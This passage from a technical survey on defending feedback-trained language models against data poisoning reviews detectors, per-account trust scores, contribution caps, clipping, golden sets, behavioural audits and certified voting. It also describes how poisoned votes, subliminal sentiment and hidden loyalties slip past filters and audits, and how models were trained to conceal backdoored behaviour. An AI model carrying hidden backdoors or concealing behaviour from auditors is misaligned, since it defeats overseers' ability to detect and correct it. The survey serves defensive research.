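| Preferred image is easy to isolate by random splits | 0.417 | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Difference is easy to isolate by random splits | 0.389 | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| Reward model scores the preferred image low | 0.657 | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| Reward model sees little advantage over the rejected image | 0.670 | 1.1% | 4.5% |

The last row is a good reason to distrust AUROC on its own. That detector's AUROC of 0.670 is slightly higher than that of the detector above it, but at a 5% false positive rate it caught 4.5% of the poisoned pairs. Flagging 5% of all pairs at random would have caught 5%. AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including ones that flag half the data, but a developer can use only the strictest thresholds.

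The best figure, 23.8%, may be too optimistic. Duan and colleagues made the poisoned pictures with one image generator, while the clean ones came from 18 others, so the detector may partly have recognised the generator rather than the poisoning. They also trained the reward model on pairs they knew to be clean, which few developers could do. A reward model trained on earlier feedback could have learned from poisoned records in it.

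A reward model's internal activations can provide more information than its final score. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) split these activations into thousands of simpler features, had GPT-4o pick out those related to safety, and kept 32. They then scored each preference pair by how much more strongly the preferred response activated the safe features than the unsafe ones. Deleting the lowest-scoring pairs made a new reward model better at judging safety. An attacker could use the same ranking to choose targets, and flipping the labels of a small number of the highest-scoring pairs did a lot of damage. The method also requires choosing which quality to score, so a safety score would not reveal a false claim about an animal.

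### What a 5% false positive rate means for 100,000 ratings

Suppose the better of the two reward-based detectors worked equally well on the thumbs-up ratings in the invented example. It would catch 8.6% of the attacker's 200 ratings, which is 17, and wrongly flag 5% of the 100,000 honest ones, which is 5,000. In general, if a share π of the records is poisoned, and the detector catches a share *d* of the poison and wrongly flags a share *f* of the clean data, then

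precision = π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*).

Here the precision is 0.34%, so a reviewer would read about 290 flagged ratings for each poisoned one. Reading ratings at random would take an average of 501 for each poisoned one, so the detector reduces the reading by less than half. To make half the flags correct while still catching only 17 poisoned ratings, the false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.017%.

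Automatic deletion would be worse, because the developer would lose 5,000 honest ratings and still keep 183 of the attacker's 200. The attacker could make up for the deleted ratings by sending 219 instead.

The same detector is far more useful after a batch test has singled out the topic. Among the topic's 700 ratings, it would flag 17 poisoned ones and 25 clean ones, a precision of 41%. It would still miss more than 90% of the poisoned ratings, so it can help a developer confirm an attack but cannot clean the data.

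Detectors designed for text have done somewhat better. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) studied an attacker who contributes questions and answers to a training set to make the model reveal other people's questions. For each question, the attacker adds an exchange in which someone asks for a question on a given topic and receives that question as the reply. The researchers mixed 100 poisoned records with 5,040 clean ones and tried three anomaly detectors, each on prompts alone, responses alone, and both together.

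The study tested ten set-ups, including an AI judge, and five of them found no poisoned records. The best result came from a detector that learns what normal responses look like. It found 38.8% of the poisoned records, and 36.9% of the records it flagged were poisoned, giving an F1 score (the harmonic mean of these two figures) of 0.378. The attack may have been easier to detect because many of its responses were questions in a dataset of answers. The same detector found no poisoned records when it looked only at the prompts.

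The researchers also set the anomaly detectors to flag 2% of the records, close to the true share of poison, which a real developer would not know. If the best detector kept the same error rates in the invented example, it would flag roughly 1,400 ratings, including 78 of the attacker's 200. Its precision would drop from 37% to under 6%, only because poison is ten times rarer in that example.

### An AI model that reads the records

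A language model can read every record, which people cannot, and can look for problems that no statistic measures. Furukawa and Oprea asked one to check each example for relevance, safety, privacy and attempts to get round safeguards. It found about 4% of the poisoned records, and only 1.7% of the records it flagged were poisoned, slightly less than the proportion poisoned in the whole dataset. This is unsurprising, because each poisoned record on its own was a sensible exchange about mathematics.

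A judge could be told much more about the attack. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Phantom Transfer*, under conditions very favourable to the defender. To create the poison, they told a model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and to answer about 52,000 ordinary prompts very briefly. They then deleted every answer that mentioned or hinted at the target. The remaining data looked like a dataset for teaching short answers, with entries such as "59°" for a temperature conversion. Models trained on it still came to favour the target. After this training, GPT-4.1 named the United Kingdom in about half of its answers to questions about its favourites, while models trained on clean data almost never named the targets.

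None of the 11 defences that the researchers applied to the data stopped the attack. One defence was a judge whose instructions gave the target, the method and examples of the hidden sentiment. It flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned records. A less informed version flagged 7.8% of comparable clean data. After filtering by the informed judge, GPT-4.1 named the United Kingdom 56% of the time, compared with 50% after the researchers deleted a tenth of the records at random. Each test had only 50 questions, so that difference could easily be chance.

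Draganov and colleagues conclude that defences of this kind cannot be relied on against sophisticated poisoning. Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion, mainly because most of the datasets were 100% poisoned. If a filter removes 6% of such a dataset, the rest is still wholly poisoned. In their tests, the effect depended on the share of poisoned records rather than the number. A mix of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean records worked about as well as one of 4,000 and 6,000. A backdoor version survived the informed judge when half the data was clean, but that is still hundreds of times the share of poison in the invented example.

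Other features of the experiment limit it too:

- The attacker had already screened the data with the same model that later served as the judge, so the judge was rereading records it had passed once. A real attacker could do this with any public model, but could not be sure which one the developer uses.
- The 11 defences include the random deletion, which nobody would expect to work.
- Rewriting every answer with another model did have an effect in some cases. For GPT-4.1 mini, it cut mentions of Reagan from 78% to 24%, although mentions of the United Kingdom rose from 36% to 52%.
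- The attacker wrote the responses, all of them short. The study did not cover reinforcement learning or people reading the data.

Even in a product such as Tencent's code completion, where users write the training text, an attacker would need to supply a large part of that text.

The informed judges did catch cruder attacks. They found every poisoned record, with almost no false alarms, in a dataset that gave a model the persona of Hitler and in two that hid coded messages in ordinary answers. An AI judge is therefore a reasonable filter against careless attackers, but a clean result should not be treated as evidence that there is no careful attacker.

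### Starting from a few confirmed cases

None of these detectors, apart from one classifier among the defences against Phantom Transfer, learns from confirmed examples of the attack. An investigation may produce some, and Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, show how much a handful can help. They start with 22 verified pictures, two clean ones from each of ten classes and two poisoned ones. Every other picture *i* gets the score

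*ĝ*ᵢ = Σⱼ exp(τ sᵢⱼ) *g*ⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τ sᵢⱼ),

where sᵢⱼ is its similarity to verified picture *j*, *g*ⱼ is 1 if that picture is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and τ sets how much the closest matches dominate. The score is a weighted vote among the 22. SAGE removes a picture when the score reaches 0.5. It learns its measure of similarity from a separate dataset, because 22 examples are too few to train a classifier.

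In a set of 50,000 pictures that included 500 poisoned ones, SAGE found at least 480 of the poisoned pictures on average against each of three attacks that use no trigger. Between 35% and 51% of the pictures it removed were clean, but these made up less than 1.1% of the clean data. Against one of these attacks, SAGE removed about 900 pictures, while a method that looks for isolated gradients removed about 20,000 to achieve the same protection.

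SAGE was less effective elsewhere. It cut the success rates of four backdoor attacks from about 90% or more of pictures to between 13% and 46%. Activation clustering cut one of these attacks from 91% to 4% but left the other three at 89% or above, which shows how much a detector's success depends on the attack. On a harder dataset with 200 classes, SAGE found only half the poison. The verified clean pictures also had to cover every class. In a separate comparison, choosing them at random raised the number of clean pictures removed from about 200 to between 1,500 and 2,200.

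At SAGE's error rates, 16% to 26% of the flags in the invented example would be correct, far more than 0.34%. However, this assumes that the error rates measured on these pictures would also hold for feedback. The attacker's prompts concern the same topic as 500 honest ratings, so a similarity score based on the text might remove the honest ratings too. A better measure for feedback would probably combine the text with details such as account age and timing. Somebody also has to confirm the first two poisoned records, and those records help only against attacks that resemble them.

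Another approach is to look for traces that a successful attack can hardly avoid leaving. Poisoned records have to push a model the same way many times to teach it something false, so they often share a phrase or link unrelated pictures to similar text. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) ranks the records by six such signs and removes those near the top of several rankings. In tests on 19 attacks against models that learn from pictures and text, it removed on average 98.4% of the poisoned data and 5.4% of the clean data, without prior information about the attack or the share of poisoned data.

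These are the best averages in this area, but they would still give a precision of under 4% in the invented example, and they might not hold there. When the researchers lowered the share of poison in one attack, TraceGuard missed the attack at all four levels they tried below 5%. It also can't reliably identify a clean dataset. It removed 5% to 10% of the records from datasets with no poison, or 20% when the data came from mixed sources.

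A high detection rate also does not always stop an attack. TraceGuard removed 91% of the poison from one attack, but the attack still succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 93% with no filter. In a follow-up test, removing all the poison cut the success rate to under 2%. On the harder dataset, SAGE found only half the poison, but that reduced successful attacks from six in 20 trials to two. A developer who filters the data therefore has to test the trained model as well.

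### Scoring the contributor

One odd vote could be a slip, but ten from the same account are harder to explain. For feedback to chatbots, user-level filtering goes back to Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, a study at Meta. Its simulated users label messages as safe or unsafe, and a classifier learns from the labels. The researchers split the data into parts and trained a model on all but one part to predict the labels in the part left out. Each label *y* (1 for unsafe, 0 for safe) then gets a trust score

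*f* = *yp* + (1 − *y*)(1 − *p*),

where *p* is the predicted probability that the message is unsafe. If the model is 90% sure that a message is unsafe and the user marks it safe, *f* is 0.1.

One of their methods combines this with the user's record:

score = α*f* + (1 − α)*g*,

where *g* is the average trust score of the same user's other labels and α sets the balance. Suppose two users give labels with *f* = 0.7, and α is 0.5. If one user's other labels average 0.9, the label scores 0.8. If the other user's average 0.2, the same label scores 0.45, and a filter with a threshold of 0.5 removes it.

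Another method first removes users who disagree with the model too often, then removes suspicious labels from the remaining users. The table gives the classifier's error rate after each kind of filtering. In the last two columns, half the users are hostile.

| Filter | All users honest | Hostile users flip 80% of labels | Hostile users send only disguised unsafe text, marked safe |
|---|---|---|---|
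| None | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Single labels | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Whole users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Whole users, then single labels | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Combined score | 4% | 15% | 30% |
| Perfect removal of hostile data | 4% | 8% | 5% |

The two-pass method comes close to the best possible result against users who flip most labels. Nearly half the labels it removed were correct, but removing the bad labels helped the classifier more than losing the correct ones hurt it.

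In the last column, every filter in the study either raised the error or failed to lower it. Part of the reason is that hostile users supply all the disguised unsafe text, always with the wrong label, so a model trained on the data learns that such text is safe and agrees with them. The filter for single labels found only 12% of the bad ones, and most of what it removed was honest. The failure of the filter for whole users is harder to explain, because everything it removed came from hostile users and it found 63% of their bad labels, yet the error rose to 38%. Ju and colleagues suggest only that the combination of difficult text and one-sided labels may be the cause.

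That column also most closely resembles a targeted attack, in which the attacker picks a subject that few honest users ask about. A filter based on disagreement would also give the invented attacker a higher trust score than a typical honest user. If the model predicts 90% approval, each of the attacker's thumbs-up votes scores 0.9, while an honest user who gives a thumbs-down to one response in ten averages 0.82.

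The experiment was also small, and its share of hostile users was extreme. Each classifier trained on about 200 messages, around ten per user, so the results rest on roughly 20 simulated people, half of them hostile. Adding the user's history again helped find poor messages among 527 real ones from conversations with Meta's BlenderBot 3, but these users had not rated anything.

*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to real votes. It trained a reward model for BlenderBot 3x, a later version of the product, on 94,428 thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Removing users who disagreed too often with the model's predictions raised the model's accuracy from 80.7% to 82.0%. Training on 22,928 labels from paid annotators instead gave 88.8%, and adding the filtered votes to those labels gave 89.2%. Filtering helped, but switching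 to about a quarter as many trusted labels helped much more. The test used only responses on which all three annotators agreed, so it could not show whether the filter had removed people with a reasonable minority view.

Xu and colleagues also found that hostile users can give honest feedback. They classed about three in ten conversations as adversarial, mostly because of offensive messages. In those conversations, annotators approved of 81% of the responses that users had liked, compared with 77% of unrated responses. In ordinary conversations, the figures were 92% and 85%. Votes from adversarial conversations were less informative but still agreed somewhat with the annotators' judgments, so a filter that ignores everyone who insults the chatbot would discard useful data.

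### Manipulated votes and multiple accounts

Dishonest voters are relatively easy to detect on public leaderboards that rank chatbots by votes. Visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one. Many people vote on the same pair, so the site knows roughly how often each model wins. Suppose model A beats model B 60% of the time. An honest account would then vote for B ten times out of ten about once in 10,000 cases. This pattern is strong evidence of dishonesty, but among 100,000 honest accounts with ten such votes each, about ten would show it by chance, and a few people may prefer B's style.

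The evidence weakens quickly when an account has few votes. An account that votes three times will choose B every time by chance 6.4% of the time. An attacker can therefore hide by spreading votes across more accounts. If the site looks only at each account's overall record, an attacker can also hide by voting normally on other pairs.

Votes on a single chatbot provide even less evidence about an account, because approval is usually high. In the invented example, 200 accounts with one vote each would have no history to score. Even twenty accounts with ten votes each would look ordinary, since an honest account that approves 90% of the time has a 35% chance of approving ten times in a row.

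A service has to give such new accounts a starting score. It could treat each one as if it already had ten average votes, with a trust score of 0.82. A single vote with a score of 0.1 would then lower the account's average to only about 0.75, so a one-vote attacker would pass. Starting new accounts at a low score would stop more attackers, but it would also block every honest person who rates one answer and never returns.

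Looking at accounts together recovers some of this evidence. Only one honest rating in 200 concerns the targeted topic, so 20 accounts that rate nothing else would be suspicious, although people with a shared interest, such as beekeepers rating answers about bees, could produce the same pattern. The attacker can also hide the pattern by rating other topics. To bring the targeted topic down to a tenth of each account's ratings, the attacker must submit 1,800 extra ratings across the 20 accounts. That makes the attack ten times as much work, and it may expose the accounts in other ways, for example if one script submits all the ratings.

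### Honest minorities

Filters based on disagreement penalize most heavily the people who are right about something that most users get wrong. The radiologists who reject a wording that everyone else likes are one example. If the model predicts 90% approval and a radiologist rejects six responses out of ten, the radiologist's average trust score is 0.42. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 would remove the radiologist and keep the hypothetical attacker, whose average is 0.9.

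The damage can grow from cycle to cycle. Once the radiologists' votes are gone, the next model predicts even higher approval for the wording they dislike, so their later votes look more suspicious. Overall accuracy may barely change. If radiologists' questions make up 2% of the test set, failing half of them lowers overall accuracy by one percentage point.

On clean data, TraceGuard removed two to four times as much when the data came from several sources, probably because legitimate differences between groups looked like poison. Li and colleagues warn that unequal removal can change the make-up of the data, and that removing someone's record does not prove that they meant harm.

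A developer can at least measure whose ratings a filter discards. If it discards 3% of ratings in English and 15% in Welsh, it needs correcting before it runs again. Comparing people with their peers would also help. If a radiologist's trust score fell because of a thumbs-down that other radiologists would also have given, a model trained on those radiologists' ratings would predict it, and the score would recover. But peer comparison also protects attackers, because 20 accounts that vote alike on one topic look like a group with a shared opinion. The developer may be able to tell attackers from a real group by checking payment details or asking staff who know the field. Until then, the developer can keep the group's votes out of training without deleting them.

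## Testing and limiting the effect of data on the model

A developer who can't tell which of the topic's 700 ratings came from the attacker can still find out how those ratings affect a model by training a trial copy on them and testing it. The developer can also limit how much any one contributor's records can change the model, so that an unnoticed attack does less damage.

### Training with and without one record

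The simplest test of this kind is in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008), which studies SpamBayes, a filter that learns how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate email. The attacker sends spam that contains a whole dictionary. The filter correctly learns that these messages are spam, but then starts to treat ordinary words as signs of spam. When the attacker controlled 1% of 10,000 training messages, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate email.

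The "reject on negative impact" defence trains a spam filter with and without a candidate message and compares the errors on separate test messages. The measured effect is the average of five trials, each with 20 training messages and 50 test messages. With so few training messages, one more can make a visible difference. Each attack message reduced the number of legitimate emails classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A threshold between those numbers caught every attack message and flagged none of 120 ordinary spam messages.

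The same test failed against spam written to block one particular email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker fills this spam with words the bid is likely to contain. The damage appears only when the bid arrives, so errors on the test messages barely change. An attacker who guessed 30% of the words in each target email changed how the filter classified 60% of those emails. Votes for a false claim about an invented animal are hard to catch with this test for the same reason, because the model's answers change only when somebody asks about the animal.

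Testing each record would also take far too much computing time for a large model. Five trials for each of the 100,200 ratings in the invented example would take 501,000 training runs, or almost a year at one minute per run. And one thumbs-up changes a large model so little that random differences between runs would hide its effect. Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining, but they too depend on choosing the right test question.

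Testing groups of records is more practical. The developer trains one checkpoint on the whole batch and another without the records on the suspicious topic, then compares them. This takes two runs, and the effects of the attacker's 200 votes add up. Grouping by topic or by linked accounts keeps those votes together, but a random group of 1,000 ratings would contain only about two of them.

### Comparing the new model with the old one

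Bursztein recommends comparing every retrained classifier with the previous one before launch. One method is a dark launch, in which both models process the same traffic but users see only the old model's output. The comparison can also use an A/B test on a fraction of the traffic, or backtesting, which runs the new model on past data.

Disagreements between two versions of a spam filter are easy to count because each version gives an email one label. They are harder to count for a chatbot, which can word the same answer in many ways and may even contradict itself if asked twice. Suppose an AI judge finds contradictions in 3% of pairs when both answers come from the old model, and in 5% when one comes from the old model and one from the new. Training probably accounts for the extra two percentage points, but most of those changes may be improvements. A third checkpoint, trained without the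 suspicious records, would show which changes depend on those records.

A dark launch covers only what users happen to ask. If a topic makes up 0.5% of requests, a sample of 1,000 will contain about five of them. Dark launches are harder to run with coding agents, because the second model needs its own isolated copy of the user's files.

A golden set is a fixed, protected set of test cases that every new checkpoint must pass. Bursztein suggests filling it with known attacks and normal content that represent what the system handles. A targeted change can still be hard to detect from the overall score. Suppose the set has 2,000 questions, 20 of them on the attacked topic, and the old model gets 10% wrong both overall and on that topic. If poisoning adds 12 errors on the topic, errors there rise from 2 to 14 out of 20, but overall accuracy falls only from 90% to 89.4%, a drop smaller than the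 standard error of 0.67 points.

The developer therefore needs test questions on each topic and a separate score for each. In *LLM Hypnosis*, for example, a general-knowledge test missed the false claim about the animal.

Developers also need to define "must pass" sensibly, because a good checkpoint can fail a case by chance. If it has a 0.1% chance of failing each of 1,000 cases, it will fail at least one of them 63% of the time. A developer can repeat the failed cases and compare the failure rate with the old model's, while still rejecting a checkpoint for even one instance of a few serious failures, such as revealing a password.

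### When poisoned data improves the score

Test scores can also make poisoned data look attractive. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, October 2026) describes an attacker who offers a dataset that raises a benchmark score and also implants a backdoor. One version poisons 5% of the training examples for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The model learns to give the content of option A whenever the answer options have a particular style of label. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on this data improved from 61.3% to 63.6% on the unmodified benchmark, and the backdoor worked in 95.8% of separate tests.

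The researchers tried 30 combinations of task, model and attack scenario. The benchmark score rose in all of them, yet the backdoor worked in 82% to 100% of tests, so a higher score is no evidence that the data is safe. The poisoned examples themselves may not have raised the score. For two of the three tasks, the comparison was with the model before any of this training, and at least 90% of the new data was clean. Fully clean data might have raised the score even more.

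The attack was much weaker with DPO, where the backdoor worked in at most 30% of tests. The models learned the poisoned preferences, but their answers only partly reflected them. Wu and colleagues ran each configuration once, and their attacker wrote complete training examples, which a user who only votes cannot do.

Flagging examples with high training loss also failed, with an AUROC of 0.03 or less on every task, because the model had learned the poisoned answers better than the clean ones. Flagging low-loss examples would have separated poisoned from clean data almost perfectly, but as with flipped preference pairs, the developer could not have known that in advance.

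In another scenario, the attacker controlled both the training data and the test, and added the same shortcut to each. Models scored over 99% on two of the three tasks while containing the backdoor. A golden set built from user feedback could have the same problem. People whose work does not depend on that feedback should therefore write or check the cases, and none of the cases should be used for training.

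### Auditing the trained model

A behavioural audit looks for problems that the fixed tests do not cover. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) compares a fine-tuned model with its starting model to find the task an attacker poisoned. The auditor does not need the training data or the weights. For the first stage, the probabilities of the five most likely tokens at each position were enough. The method suits continual training because the developer always has the previous checkpoint for comparison.

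The method assumes that the poisoned task is on a list the auditor chose in advance. A list that includes "answering questions about animals" might still miss an attack that involves only one animal. An auditor would have found the preference for the United Kingdom in *Phantom Transfer* only by thinking to ask about favourites.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) tested a harder case, in which models secretly favoured a particular party in narrow circumstances. An automated auditor talked to each model at five levels of advantage, and a judge scored the conversations. The scores barely distinguished these models from normal ones at the first four levels, and did so clearly only at the highest, which the paper calls unrealistic.

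Monitoring the data gave more useful evidence. When 12.5% of the training samples were poisoned, seven samples received the highest concern score, and five of them were poisoned. At 3.125%, three samples received the highest score, and one was poisoned. The behaviour still appeared in 55% to 65% of tests across the doses. A few correctly flagged samples are enough to start an investigation, but removing them would leave nearly all the poisoned samples in place.

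Audits may work better on models that have not been trained to hide their behaviour. *AuditBench* (2026) provides models with known hidden behaviours for testing audit methods. After the first round of training, the models often revealed the behaviour when asked directly, so the researchers trained them to resist such questions, using two methods. One was KTO, the algorithm that learns from single votes. Feedback can therefore, in principle, also teach a model to conceal its behaviour, although nobody has shown that an ordinary user could do this in a live product.

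### A cap on each contributor

Limits on influence work even when nobody knows what to test for. The simplest limit caps how many records each account can contribute. Suppose the 100,000 honest ratings in the invented example come from 20,000 people, of whom 18,000 give two ratings each and 2,000 give 32 each. The attacker still wants 200 votes in training.

| Cap per account | Accounts the attacker needs | Honest ratings kept | Attacker's share of the data |
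|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100,000 | 0.20% |
| 10 | 20 | 56,000 | 0.36% |
| 2 | 100 | 40,000 | 0.50% |
| 1 | 200 | 20,000 | 0.99% |

A tighter cap means the attacker needs more accounts, but it also discards honest data. If the attacker still obtains enough accounts to cast all 200 votes, those votes make up a larger share of the remaining data. With a cap of one, their share is five times what it would be without a cap.

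A cap on each account's ratings of one topic should remove fewer honest ratings. Most people rate responses on many subjects, so a limit of two per topic would exclude few of their ratings and still force the attacker to use 100 accounts. The attacker might get around the limit by rating closely related topics that the developer's software counts separately.

The period a cap covers matters as much as the number of ratings it allows. A cap of ten ratings per five-hour cycle lets one account submit 336 a week, which is enough for a slow attack. A weekly or monthly limit closes this gap. Caps also increase demand for fake accounts. Bursztein calls the widespread use of rate limits a major reason for the growth of black markets in accounts and internet addresses.

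Instead of a hard cap, a developer can give repeated contributions less weight, which Bursztein also suggests. If an account's first rating counts fully, its second counts half, its third a third and so on, then 200 ratings from one account have a total weight of about 5.9. An attacker with 20 accounts would need more than 12,000 ratings from each to reach a combined weight of 200. An honest user who gives 32 ratings has a total weight of about four, so frequent users still have more influence than occasional ones.

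### Clipping and trimming

Caps count records, but some records change the weights more than others. Clipping limits the size of each record's gradient *g*:

*g* ← *g* · min(1, *C*/‖*g*‖),

where *C* is the largest size allowed. If an update averages *n* gradients, *m* poisoned records can contribute at most *mC*/*n* to the average. The attacker's 200 votes among 100,200 ratings could therefore contribute at most 0.2% of *C*. This prevents one extreme record from having the effect of 50 normal ones, but ordinary-looking votes may all be below the limit already. It is more useful to add up each account's gradients first and clip the total, so that 200 votes from one account count no more than a single large one. Two hundred separate accounts would still get round this.

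The developer can also remove the records that could do the most harm if someone had altered them. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) do this in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, using the same linear version of DPO as in their study of attacks. In this version, flipping a pair's label changes its gradient by an amount that depends only on how different the two responses are. The developer can therefore rank all the pairs before training and remove the *K* with the largest possible effect. A milder version of this method keeps those pairs but gives them less weight.

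The method limits the damage from any choice of up to *K* flipped labels, but the developer has to know how many labels an attacker might flip. The guarantee doesn't hold if the attacker flips more than *K* labels, and setting *K* higher than necessary discards more good data.

In the main experiment, the attacker flipped 48,000 of 160,000 preference pairs. When the attacker chose the pairs with the greatest potential effect, removing 48,000 pairs brought the model much closer to one trained on clean data, reducing a measure of the difference from 0.155 to 0.018. This result is almost guaranteed, because the defence removes the same kind of pair the attacker chose.

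A second attacker chose pairs to steer the model towards a particular target. A penalty for moving away from the starting model left a difference of 0.130 under this attack, and adding trimming reduced it only to 0.118. With fewer flipped labels, the defence itself could do more harm than the attack, so trimming is poorly suited to an attack on 0.2% of the data.

### Keeping the new model close to the old one

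The penalty in that experiment is a common way to stop one batch from changing a model too much. Take a model with a single weight, *θ*. The old value is *θ*₀, and the new data alone would move it to *a*. Training with the penalty minimises

½(*θ* − *a*)² + ½λ(*θ* − *θ*₀)²,

which gives *θ* = (*a* + λ*θ*₀)/(1 + λ). When λ is 1, the weight moves halfway to *a*.

In continual training, the result depends on which model counts as the old one. If each cycle treats the latest checkpoint as the old model and the attacker keeps pulling the weight towards *a*, the remaining distance halves each time. After five cycles, or about a day, the weight has moved 97% of the way. If the penalty always refers to the original model, the weight stays at the halfway point, but honest feedback can't move it further either.

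*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* shows that if an attacker keeps poisoning a fixed share of the training rounds and shifts the data in a consistent direction, in some cases no penalty on changes to the model can guarantee that it settles on the right answer. A penalty strong enough to block the attack also blocks learning from real changes in the data that look the same.

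For rare attacks, the paper proposes measuring the change in the weights themselves. A large change can come from poisoned data or from clean data correcting earlier poison, so the method compares the last two updates in a way that cancels the influence of everything before them. If the score is far above its recent average, the system discards both updates, because the method can't identify which one was poisoned.

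In tests on two image classifiers with 10 of 100 rounds poisoned, the score detected every attack. Only the last layer of one classifier was trained, and the other classifier was a small network. On one of the two datasets, accuracy stayed "deceptively stable" under attack, so monitoring accuracy would have missed it. The full method stores about 3*p*² numbers for a model with *p* weights, which is impossible for a language model. Approximations can reduce this to a multiple of *p*. The alarm compares the score with a recent average, so it could miss slow poisoning.

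### Guarantees against every attack within a budget

The results so far concern attacks that researchers thought to try. Certified robustness is a mathematical proof that no attack within a stated budget can change the model's output, or raise its error, beyond a stated limit.

One way to get such a proof is to split the training records into separate parts, train a model on each part and let the models vote. A poisoned record can affect only one model. At worst, that model switches from the leading answer to the runner-up, which narrows the gap between them by two votes. If the leading answer has *V*₁ votes and the runner-up *V*₂, then *k* poisoned records cannot change the result as long as

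*V*₁ − *V*₂ ≥ 2*k* + 1.

If 20 models vote 15 to 5 for an answer, up to four poisoned records cannot change the result. The proof holds for any content the attacker might choose, including an unknown type of backdoor, but it does not show that the original answer was correct.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends this to models that write text. The models vote on each token, add the winner to the answer and then vote on the next one. The closest of these votes limits how strong a guarantee can be for the whole passage.

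The experiments used DPO to train models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on human preferences, splitting the data into 20 parts and training one model on each. With one poisoned record, plain voting guaranteed that the first token would not change in 86% to 95% of answers, and the guarantee covered about six tokens on average. With nine poisoned records, the most that voting among 20 models can protect against, it guaranteed the first token in only 10% to 46% of answers. It is easier to prove that an attacker cannot make the models continue a particular harmful reply. That guarantee covered 20 to 25 tokens on average with one poisoned record and 8 to 9 with nine.

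Voting helped against a real attack far more than these guarantees suggest. When 10% of the preference data was poisoned to promote Tesla, voting cut the attack success rate on one model from 48.9% to 5.7%.

The strongest guarantee was for a narrower task, choosing which software tool an agent should call. Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 examples among 500 copies of a model with 1 billion parameters. For the median test case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to cause a different valid call. The system chose the right tool 67% of the time, up from 40% for the model without this training. But a response took 150 seconds on one graphics processor, versus 0.3 seconds for a single model. Running all the copies in parallel would restore the speed but would need much more hardware.

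To guarantee an answer against the 200 votes in the invented example, a developer would need at least 401 models, all in agreement. If all of an account's ratings went to the same model, each account could affect only one model, and 41 models could protect against an attacker with 20 accounts. Continual training makes the guarantee harder to keep, because a model that learned from poison in one cycle carries it into the next. The guarantee then has to cover the attacker's accounts from every cycle since the last clean start.

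### Attackers who watch each update

When a product retrains every few hours, an attacker can see the effect of one batch before choosing the next. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) developed a guarantee for this situation in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*. Their learner updates after every record. Each record has a fixed chance ε of coming from the attacker, who knows the learner's current state and can choose any record within a permitted range.

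An attacker who can watch the model as it learns can do more damage. Suppose the learner keeps a running average, *θ* ← (1 − η)*θ* + η*z*, where *z* is the new record and η sets the size of each step. An attacker who plans everything in advance can pull the average in one direction, but one who sees the current value can increase the error further by pushing in whichever direction chance has already moved it.

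The guarantee says that the attacker's long-run average gain cannot exceed the largest possible value of

E[λ(*θ*′)] + ℓ(*θ*) − λ(*θ*),

over all permitted states and poisoned records. Here ℓ is the harm the attacker wants, *θ* and *θ*′ are the model before and after an update, and λ is any function the developer chooses. Over many updates, the rises and falls in λ cancel out, so only the average harm remains. A well-chosen λ gives a tight limit, but finding one is hard. Bose and colleagues managed it for estimating averages and for linear classifiers, which make decisions from a weighted sum of features.

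They then chose learning settings that balanced accuracy on clean data against this limit. In tests on telling pairs of images apart, such as a handwritten 1 from a 7, none of the attacks they tried exceeded the limit when they poisoned 1% to 5% of the records. For their test on human feedback, they used an existing language model, BERT, to turn each prompt and response into features, and trained only a linear reward model on those features. They did not train a chatbot on the reward model's scores.

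The assumptions also fit live feedback imperfectly. They assume that honest users behave the same way over time and that the attacker's share of the records stays constant, but a real attacker can send a burst. The guarantee applies to the long-run average, so an individual checkpoint could be much worse than the limit.

A defence by Yang, Lyu and colleagues, in *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, is designed specifically for reinforcement learning from human preferences. The system asks people to compare a new behaviour with a fixed reference *m* times, and the attacker can change up to *C* of the answers. If the new behaviour wins a share *o* of the comparisons, the defence raises this to

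*o*′ = *o* + γ(1 − *o*), where γ = *C*/(*C* + *m*).

If 10 of 100 comparisons are open to attack, a share of 60% becomes about 64%. The higher estimate makes the system more likely to keep trying behaviours that an attacker may have made look bad. The researchers prove that, with enough comparisons and a known *C*, the system will probably learn a policy close to the best one.

The paper tests the defence on an agent moving around an 11-by-11 grid. Under attack, the agent chose the best action 97.72% of the time, the same as an undefended agent without an attack. But the paper's settings and formulas imply about 8 trillion comparisons for each action, and the attacker could change only about 5 million of them, or one in 1.6 million. Changing so few would hardly affect an undefended agent either, so the experiment is very weak evidence that the defence works. In a chatbot, most responses get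 one rating or none, and a developer could enforce a limit such as *C* only by controlling how many accounts an attacker can use.

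## Human review of feedback records

Tests and limits on training can work without anyone reading the feedback, but a reviewer may notice something that no test looks for, such as 200 prompts that all lead the model towards the same invented animal. Reviewers also sometimes misjudge honest feedback and miss poisoned feedback that looks normal.

A review gate is a point in the training cycle that data or a checkpoint cannot pass until a person approves it. At a data gate, the 700 ratings on the suspicious topic stay in storage while somebody reads them, and the developer can train on the other 99,500 in the meantime. With monitoring, training continues while people look, so a checkpoint may have learned from the poisoned data before anyone raises an alarm. An audit starts when the model is already in use, so it can lead only to a repair. A gate that opens automatically if nobody reviews the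 data within five hours amounts to monitoring, because training can go ahead without approval.

### Choosing what people read

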